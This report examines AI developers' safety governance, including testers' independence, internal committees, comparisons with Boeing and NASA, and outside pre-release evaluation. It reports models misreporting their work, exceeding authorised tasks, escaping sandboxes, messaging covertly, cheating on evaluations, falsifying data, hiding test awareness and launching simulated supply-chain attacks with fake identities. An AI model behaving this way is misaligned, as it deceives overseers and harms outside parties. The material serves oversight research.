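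OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on intervening when models misbehave, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If every major lab has the problem, OpenAI's culture is a less convincing explanation for it, although the labs may all be under the same commercial pressure. No court has ruled on the suit's claims.

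Devin Kim, an early engineer at Musk's AI company, xAI, is suing over his dismissal in September 2025, which he says came just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. By Kim's account, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions. If he is right, Musk's support for safety testing didn't protect him from his supervisor. Kim has reasons to tell the story this way, since he is seeking damages and now leads a safety nonprofit. The Spokesman-Review reported that xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

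Three employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

### A cancelled launch and two pauses

The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it had shelved the release. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers had flagged during internal testing that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised.

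Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original report didn't identify the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model had improved in other ways, and gave up less often when a task became hard. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

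This testimony comes from a named executive who has an interest in making her department look effective. But OpenAI also gave up a planned launch, which is stronger evidence than anything it could say about its culture. The decision shows that an unfavourable internal result can stop a release.

The safety duty and the commercial one largely agreed here, so this doesn't mean that safety took priority over commerce. A business that lets a model work unsupervised doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that also gave effective advice on making a weapon.

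The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called it the company's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by the company's figures, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If this model replaced the cancelled one, OpenAI lost between two and a half and seven weeks.

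OpenAI also paused training twice. The first pause, in August, came after an unreleased model escaped. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

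OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. After July, the company had cut some of the environments' internet connections but kept others for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all the services that were still connected. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access for the time being, as described in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

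These findings come from OpenAI's own statements. They suggest that the holes were numerous and not easy to see, which favours an innocent explanation in the California case. But the company found them within days once it stopped to look, so it could perhaps have found them before July.

The September pause is slightly better evidence of internal influence than the August one. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. In September, by its own account, it discovered the breach itself and stopped work before any outsider was seriously harmed. But journalists, politicians and rival companies were watching by then, so the pause may also reflect outside pressure.

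All three decisions came after the July attack, so they can't show whether safety staff would have prevailed without it. In the earlier formula, a public disaster raises everyone's estimate of p and probably lowers D, because a tester who asks for more time can point to Hugging Face and few managers will want to argue. That effect could fade as people forget. A delay in a year without a public disaster, based on an internal test that no outsider knew about, would be much better evidence, but companies have little reason to announce one.

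### Who speaks and who stays silent

The public record overrepresents cases in which safety teams failed to change a decision. When a safety team persuades a manager to delay a launch by two weeks, the public usually sees only the launch and never learns that there was an argument, but if the manager refuses, somebody may resign and explain why. The record also leaves out people who lost the argument and said nothing.

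Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections at each of two companies, one cautious and one reckless. Managers at the cautious company accept 80, and one in five of the 20 people they overrule goes public. Managers at the reckless company accept only 20, but the staff there are more afraid, and one in 20 of the 80 people overruled goes public. Outsiders hear four complaints about each company and can't tell which one is reckless.

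Employees have some reason to fear speaking out. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get permission before reporting problems to the authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy respected employees' rights and that it had already changed its processes, according to The Decoder.

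Even a senior employee may feel that criticising their company is risky. When Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company's treatment of a small policy nonprofit in October 2025, he began by saying that he was possibly risking his "whole career" (Fortune, 2025). He wasn't discussing a safety test, but OpenAI's internal testers also depend on the company for their jobs when they report bad results.

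Twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot if Musk won. Someone who speaks against his financial interest is probably sincere, but he can still be wrong, particularly about work he didn't see. Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was impossible to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

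Most of these cases come from OpenAI. Pressure may be stronger there, or the company may have more former employees willing to talk and more reporters interested in them. Staff at other developers could be silent because they are content, or because they have more to lose by speaking out.

Interviews with current employees avoid part of this problem. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Many described their work as reactive, with companies acting once the press or regulators put pressure on them. The sequence of events at OpenAI in 2026 fits that description well.

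*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and had trouble expressing their concerns in the metrics that managers cared about. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on. They also took a personal risk when they raised a problem.

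A wider study, *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), had similar results. It surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what these workers could do about their concerns, and even people with some authority often failed to resolve them.

People who volunteer to talk about ethics at work may be unusually frustrated, so interviews don't remove the selection problem. Many participants also worked on issues such as privacy or fairness rather than on tests for dangerous abilities. None of the three studies measured how often a safety team asked for a delay and got one. A developer could publish that figure for its own releases without revealing anything about how its models work.

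## Separating safety from product inside the company

A developer worried about pressure on its testers can change who they report to. In the full version of this remedy, safety staff form a separate function whose head doesn't report to anyone responsible for launching products. The function has its own budget and computing power, and the company can't release a model without the function's approval.

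Each of these powers would help in a different way with the invented hacking test, in which a model scored 38% after one week and 55% after four. A separate reporting line lowers D in the earlier formula, because the manager who promised the launch date can't give a tester a poor review for asking for three more weeks. A separate budget pays for those weeks. If she also has a say over release, the launch team has to address her report. A company may grant one of these powers without the others, and a tester with a sympathetic boss but no budget for computing will still stop after one week.

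The tester still works for the developer and may still own shares in it. A chief executive or board above her remains responsible for both product and safety, so they now face the conflict. They have more authority to settle it but often more to gain from the launch.

### The three lines of defence

Banks have a standard way of dividing this work into three lines of defence, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in an influential 2013 paper. The first line is the staff who take risks and are responsible for them, such as a bank's traders. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who set limits for the traders and challenge their judgement. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly and reports to the board.

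Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, adapted the three lines model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). At an AI developer, the research and product teams would own the risk. In the hacking example, they would build the AI system and run early tests, while the safety function would choose the threats, set the stopping rule and question whether a score from a single week could be trusted. Internal auditors might review the last ten releases to check whether the testers followed the stopping rule and whether the summaries the chief executive read matched the logs, but they wouldn't test the system themselves.

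Schuett made a fuller case for an internal audit team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He argued that it could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than management would, and take reports from whistleblowers. He admitted that there was little empirical evidence for these benefits, and that internal audit could add friction and expense.

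The banks' experience is a reason for caution. After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that three lines of defence had not prevented control failures, partly because banks had blurred the lines and partly because staff who earned revenue had higher status than those who checked them. AI developers could easily repeat this difference in status, because a researcher who trains a famous model has more standing in the company than someone who audits its paperwork, regardless of their formal positions.

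Developers have adopted parts of this model. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve of the safety frameworks it compared in December 2025. Under Anthropic's policy at that time, an outside party would review about once a year whether the company had followed its own procedures, and internal reviewers would do so more often. The reviewers would check only procedure, so they could approve a badly designed test if staff had run it as planned. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document written to satisfy new laws, mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of the risk staff, but doesn't identify the reviewers or have them report directly to the board.

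### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a second line of defence, but its weakness is that it advises the leaders who appoint it. Those leaders also control the money, because the Preparedness Framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for providing the resources to carry it out, including any extra work on safeguards. The group can comment on proposed changes to the framework, but leadership decides on those too. An executive who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore overrule the group, leave its work understaffed or change the rule.

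The group has some protection against being quietly ignored. OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. A researcher at the company could therefore find out that it had launched a model against the group's advice. Outsiders have less information about the group. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". The framework published that week didn't name the other members, so the public couldn't tell how many of them were also responsible for releasing products.

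A reviewing body also depends on executives to send it models. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, about an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Murati said that Sam Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board, and that this wasn't true. She now runs a rival company, but she was testifying under oath. If her account is right, the board's independence didn't matter in that case, because someone could bypass it.

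OpenAI created a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024. Its first members included Altman and several heads of technical teams, so some of the people overseeing releases were also producing them. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

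The company's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the original nonprofit kept control of it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett described the committee's expected role as "pretty active", with the right to control safety procedures and halt the release of models.

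The directors also have an unusual legal duty. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, they may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this removes the conflict between their duties to the mission and to shareholders. But OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security decision, and the same directors must still consider shareholders' interests in other decisions.

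Kolter gave the best evidence that the committee uses its power. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said that nobody had pushed back. The trial was under way in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so alarm over the attack can't explain those delays. The public still doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee, so the delays could have been brief and procedural or long and prompted by dangerous results.

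The committee is less independent in practice than on paper. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI must have at least two such directors, including the committee's chair, within a year of the restructuring. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but each joined both boards and ran a company that OpenAI advertised as a customer. Not For Private Gain also points out that the committee's members are part-time and that there is no public sign that they have staff. Without staff, a committee has to base its questions on what management chooses to show it.

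That may have mattered before the Hugging Face attack. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about either event. The committee could have halted a release, but the dangerous decision was whether to let a test continue, and no release was planned.

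OpenAI has since added checks before the release decision. In November it wrote that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches the public. The new reviews cover the stage at which the July attack happened. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, under the board committee's oversight. The word "may" leaves it unclear who decides when a case is serious enough for the group to see.

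### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gave one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making its safety framework work. Under the version in force until February 2026, this officer and the chief executive together made the main decisions about models' dangerous abilities and safeguards. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. The policy also called for internal teams to comment on each report about a model's abilities, partly to find weaknesses before the two executives decided.

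Anthropic's officer therefore had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because he took part in the decision, but he wasn't necessarily separate from the product. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models about as well as anyone could and had the status that bank compliance officers often lacked, but he also had a large stake in the company and a senior role in the research he was supposed to restrain.

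The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a more distant check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They can appoint some of the company's directors, rising over time to a majority. The trustees don't approve models, so if they thought Anthropic was releasing them recklessly, they would have to work through the directors, who could replace the chief executive. That is a powerful threat, but it is poorly suited to smaller decisions, such as whether to extend testing by three weeks. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

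Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its 2025 framework named several bodies that might review and approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability, including an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google, its parent company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. The framework didn't specify who appointed the members or what would happen if the councils disagreed with the head of the company.

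| Body | Who appoints it | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Recommends | Chief executive or delegate |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Can delay or halt it | No executive, on paper |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Anthropic | Shares key safety decisions with the chief executive | The board |
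| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | None directly, but appoints directors | A large majority of shareholders can change its rules |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) | Not published | Can review and approve safety plans | Not published |

None of these arrangements gives testers a manager, a budget and a veto that are all independent of the part of the company that builds the models. The people most directly involved in testing have the least independence, and the most independent bodies are at board level, far from that work.

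### How engineers grade independence

Engineers in other industries have written rules for how separate a checker must be, and the required distance grows with the possible harm. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, has four levels:

| Level | Who does the check | Equivalent in the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but anyone who does it must be a different person from the author | A teammate may look over the results |
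| I1 | The check is compulsory, and a different person must do it | A teammate must look over the results |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct manager | A tester from another team reviews them |
| I3 | Someone independent of the whole department in management, resources and release authority | A tester whose boss, computing budget and sign-off all lie outside the department that built the model |

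The carmaker first rates how dangerous a failure would be. For the most dangerous category, which could include a brake fault, the overall safety assessment has to meet level I3. The assessor can still work for the carmaker.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, similarly sets three levels of independence for assessors: an independent person, an independent department or an independent organisation. If a failure could kill very many people, the standard requires an independent organisation. This can be an in-house body if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers.

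IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, instead uses the technical, managerial and financial independence described earlier, with some differences. For technical independence, the checkers must have taken no part in developing the system and must form their own understanding of the problem. For managerial independence, they must also be free to report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence only requires that the development group doesn't control their budget, so another part of the same company can pay. When a failure could kill people, engineers generally expect all three.

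An AI developer would fall near the top of any of these scales. The Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the IEC ladder, harm that severe would require an independent organisation.

To satisfy the strictest rules without going outside the company, OpenAI would have to build something like a second, smaller laboratory. Its testers would answer to the board's safety committee, which would set their pay and give them a fixed share of the company's computing power. They would get unreleased versions of each model and build their own tools, because a reviewer who only reads the launch team's report would see 38% and could not find the 55%. They would decide when to stop testing and send their findings to the committee before any executive edited them. The committee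 would then approve or refuse the release. It already has that power, but OpenAI apparently has no such laboratory to support it.

The comparison is limited because a car's brakes have a defined job, and engineers can list most of the ways they might fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general AI model, so an assessor has fewer fixed requirements to check and has to use more judgement. That seems to be a reason for more independence, but the assessor also needs to know more about the system, which is harder from a distance.

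### Boeing's employees as deputies of the regulator

Aviation has long used the opposite approach, in which the checker stays inside the product organisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some Boeing engineers do so on its behalf. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting official would. But their job has a built-in conflict of obligation, because Boeing pays them and they owe the FAA an honest judgement about whether Boeing's work meets the rules.

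In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, it surveyed these employees. A US House committee investigation later revealed the results. Of those surveyed, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures don't show how often the pressure changed a decision, but they suggest that many of these employees had reason to expect a high D.

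Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House committee found that years earlier, in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the software and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Several employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result and didn't tell the agency, even though such inside knowledge is the reason for keeping checkers close to the product.

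Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at makers of large aircraft, and assign its own advisers to keep in touch with them. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work can face civil penalties. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving the employees other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. A manager can therefore break the law by making the same engineer responsible for both the FAA check and the schedule.

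The law also set up a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024 after reviewing more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewing more than 250 people. It found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the management of these employees, but that it could still retaliate through their salaries and the rankings it uses to help decide whom to lay off. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers believed about the company's safety culture and what other employees experienced.

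So the reform helped, but a new reporting line wasn't enough while the company kept control of pay and job security. An AI developer that moved its testers under a head of safety would have the same problem if the head of research still influenced their bonuses. There would also be no government agency with a legal right to the testers' honest opinion, as there was for Boeing's engineers even in 2016.

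### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA had a separate safety organisation when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but contributed little. They also depended for much of their funding on the shuttle programme, which they were supposed to oversee.

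The managers also had a deadline. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screen saver that counted down to the date. According to the board, NASA had seen foam fall off on earlier flights without disaster and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board didn't think anyone had knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew's lives.

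The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body allowed to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This arrangement is close to the strictest level in the engineering standards, applied inside a single agency.

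By early 2005, NASA had set up a version in which the chief engineer at headquarters gave selected experts personal authority over technical areas. Soon after Michael Griffin became administrator that April, NASA instead ran this authority through the engineering departments of its centres, where many of the people who understood the hardware already worked. These engineers could work beside a programme, but their authority and funding didn't come from its manager. If they disagreed with the manager, they could take the dispute up a separate chain that ended with the administrator.

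The system faced a serious test in June 2006, at the review before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no-go" because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

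Separation didn't give the safety side a veto in this case, but it did change how the disagreement was handled. During Columbia's last flight, engineers' concerns were lost between meetings. In 2006, two senior officials put their objection on record, and the man who overruled them had to explain his decision in public. He may have been right. An independent authority can be too cautious, and someone has to be able to decide that a risk is worth taking.

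The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the technical authority improved safety. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that average rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so any improvement can't be credited to the technical authority alone.

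### What separated testers might lose

Testers who work alongside the people training a model hear about problems early. People who favour integration argue that a separate safety function would lose that knowledge and its influence over the design. With separate teams, the model's builders might come to see the testers as an obstacle, and the best researchers may not want to be testers. OpenAI has repeatedly moved towards integration. After the disputed changes to its Preparedness team, Constantin observed that no single team had a complete view.

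The Boeing and NASA cases both support part of this objection. An international group of regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX in 2019 found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and even an independent regulator can't catch faults in software it doesn't understand. NASA's safety staff in 2003 were separate on the organisation chart but lacked the independent funding and engineering authority to challenge the programme. Moving AI testers to a separate team without giving them that funding and authority could leave them equally unable to challenge product decisions.

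Missing knowledge was only part of the problem. At Boeing, NASA and OpenAI, people close to the work had noticed something, but the information didn't reach anyone both willing and able to act on it. Boeing's employees knew about the simulator result. NASA's engineers suspected that the wing was damaged and asked for pictures. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages in May 2026, two months before the attack. Better integration might have helped OpenAI's staff understand what they saw, but it would do little for someone who understands the danger and is afraid to report it.

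The objection about late influence is also partly about timing. A team that sees only the finished model can do little except approve or block it, and would have been no use in July, when the model was still being tested. But checkers can have a separate reporting line and still be involved early. IEEE 1012 describes an "integrated" arrangement in which checkers work alongside the developers and comment on unfinished work, while a different organisation manages and pays them. The standard acknowledges that people who help shape a design may lose some of their technical independence when they later judge it.

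That drawback might be acceptable, since the agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues were biased whether or not they had met the people they represented. If AI testers are similar, whom they think they are working for matters more than where they sit. But the meetings in the experiments were brief, and testers may spend years alongside the same colleagues, so a company might also rotate its testers between model teams.

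Even when an internal function is well designed, outsiders have only the company's word for it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that people are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. They want outside auditors to examine how a developer makes safety decisions, as well as its models. An auditor reviewing an internal function could start with the weakness that the Boeing panel found, and ask who sets the testers' pay and who ranks them when the company cuts jobs.

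## Outside testing of models before release

A developer can let an outside organisation test a model before release. These testers took no part in building the model and don't answer to the manager who promised the launch. D in the earlier formula is usually lower for them than for an employee, although they may worry about not being invited back.

Outside testing before release was rare in 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* challenged the common belief that METR routinely tested new models before launch. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Stein-Perlman knew of only one recent case, in which Google DeepMind had apparently shared Gemini models with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers got a version with its safety training intact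 and couldn't fine-tune it (train it further). He didn't count red-teaming by individual experts, who might each spend ten hours with a model, whereas a specialist team might spend 10,000 hours developing its tests.

Outside testing has since become much more common. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 evaluation reports produced in partnership with developers between August 2024 and September 2026, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, wrote in May 2026 that it had been working with all the frontier labs on pre-deployment tests. But coverage is still uneven. METR's report on GPT-4o appeared about three months after the model launched, and its list includes no report on GPT-6 Astra.

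### From the agreement to the system card

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, so its procedure is relatively easy to follow.

| Step | What usually happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The tester signs a non-disclosure agreement | The developer chooses whom to invite |
| Model | The tester gets remote access to a final or near-final version | The developer |
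| Time | The tester has anything from a few days to several weeks | The developer |
| Tests | The tester runs its own tasks, often with technical advice from the developer | Mostly the tester |
| Draft | The developer checks for errors and confidential information | The developer, for anything not yet public |
| System card | The developer publishes a summary of the results | The developer |
| Release | The developer launches, delays or cancels | The developer |

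The excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) define confidential information broadly, including the tester's own work and anything produced by a model version that OpenAI hasn't released. Testers need written approval to publish this material. Once a model is public, they can generally publish results from the public version. But a company rarely releases the version it has stripped of safeguards, so under this wording a tester could still need permission to publish the most alarming results after launch. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and promises that payment never depends on the results. METR declines payment but accepts free use of the models.

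For its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Apollo had more limited access when it tested GPT-6 Astra later that summer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo tested the model for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them.

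The AI Security Institute prepares for short deadlines by designing its experiments and drafting its report before the model arrives. It has also considered running most of its tests on an earlier "proxy" model, but nobody has settled how closely the proxy would have to resemble the new model.

Outside testers mostly choose their own methods, with some help. OpenAI gives them advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex. This makes inexperienced testers less likely to underestimate the model, but a tester who relied only on this advice would share the company's blind spots. Testers who get help from the developer can still reach results it doesn't welcome. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that UK AISI used to test GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and the institute's experts found a single attack method that worked on all of them.

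METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

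The developer also decides how prominently to present the findings. OpenAI opened the Astra system card with seven important points about the model's safety, including that it was better aligned than its predecessor. UK AISI had found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulated tests. OpenAI reported this in the card's eighth section, but not among the seven points.

### What each kind of access can show

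Suppose an outside tester runs the earlier hacking test through the public interface, and the model refuses 70 of the 100 tasks. The tester has learned something about the safeguards but little about the model's ability. A criminal who found a way around the safeguards might get much better results.

To measure what a model can do, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, with the company's filters switched off. If that version can't do a task, customers probably can't get the protected version to do it either. Testers also need the protected version to find out whether the safeguards work. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave both versions to biology and cybersecurity testers, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio contributed its Virology Capabilities Test. UK AISI also asks for fine-tuning access, which matters most if someone might steal the model, because a thief could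 retrain it.

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, can help a tester tell whether the model failed a task on purpose. It may also show that the model took a shortcut or suspected it was being tested. Developers don't give every tester the same access. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning but Apollo couldn't, so Apollo had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

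The deepest form of access lets testers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Activations can contain signs of test awareness that don't appear in what the model writes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. Methods for reading activations are new and can misidentify what a model is representing, but testers who see only the answers cannot use them.

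### When a model suspects a test

Suppose a model would misbehave in one in ten real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing in 100 test runs, the chance of it behaving well in all of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so a clean result would be strong evidence against that rate of misbehaviour. If it suspected a test in 95 of the runs, the chance would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it suspected a test in every run, a clean result would be certain and the tester would learn nothing from it.

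Testers need to read the model's reasoning to set aside the 95 suspicious runs and see that only five are left as evidence. If they see only the model's behaviour, all 100 runs look equally reassuring.

Apollo and OpenAI tested this effect on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by editing its reasoning. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, but they needed permission to edit it as well as read it.

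The same problem affects Apollo's results for Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

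Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put an AI agent in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

### Results that differed from the developer's

As with GPT-5.4, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human, in hours, if the model can complete it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

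| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tests' reliable range |

The estimate in the first row, 11.3 hours, follows METR's standard method, so a developer in a hurry could have published only that one. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. The following month, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability, so the problem wasn't limited to METR's tasks.

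METR still concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model was below the lower threshold, High. METR's conclusion is consistent with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

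The disagreement over Astra was more direct. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which a model working on a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attempted this in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted systems and didn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

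UK AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. It wrote malicious code for an outside project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. This happened in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. In a separate test, the institute found no sabotage of AI safety research.

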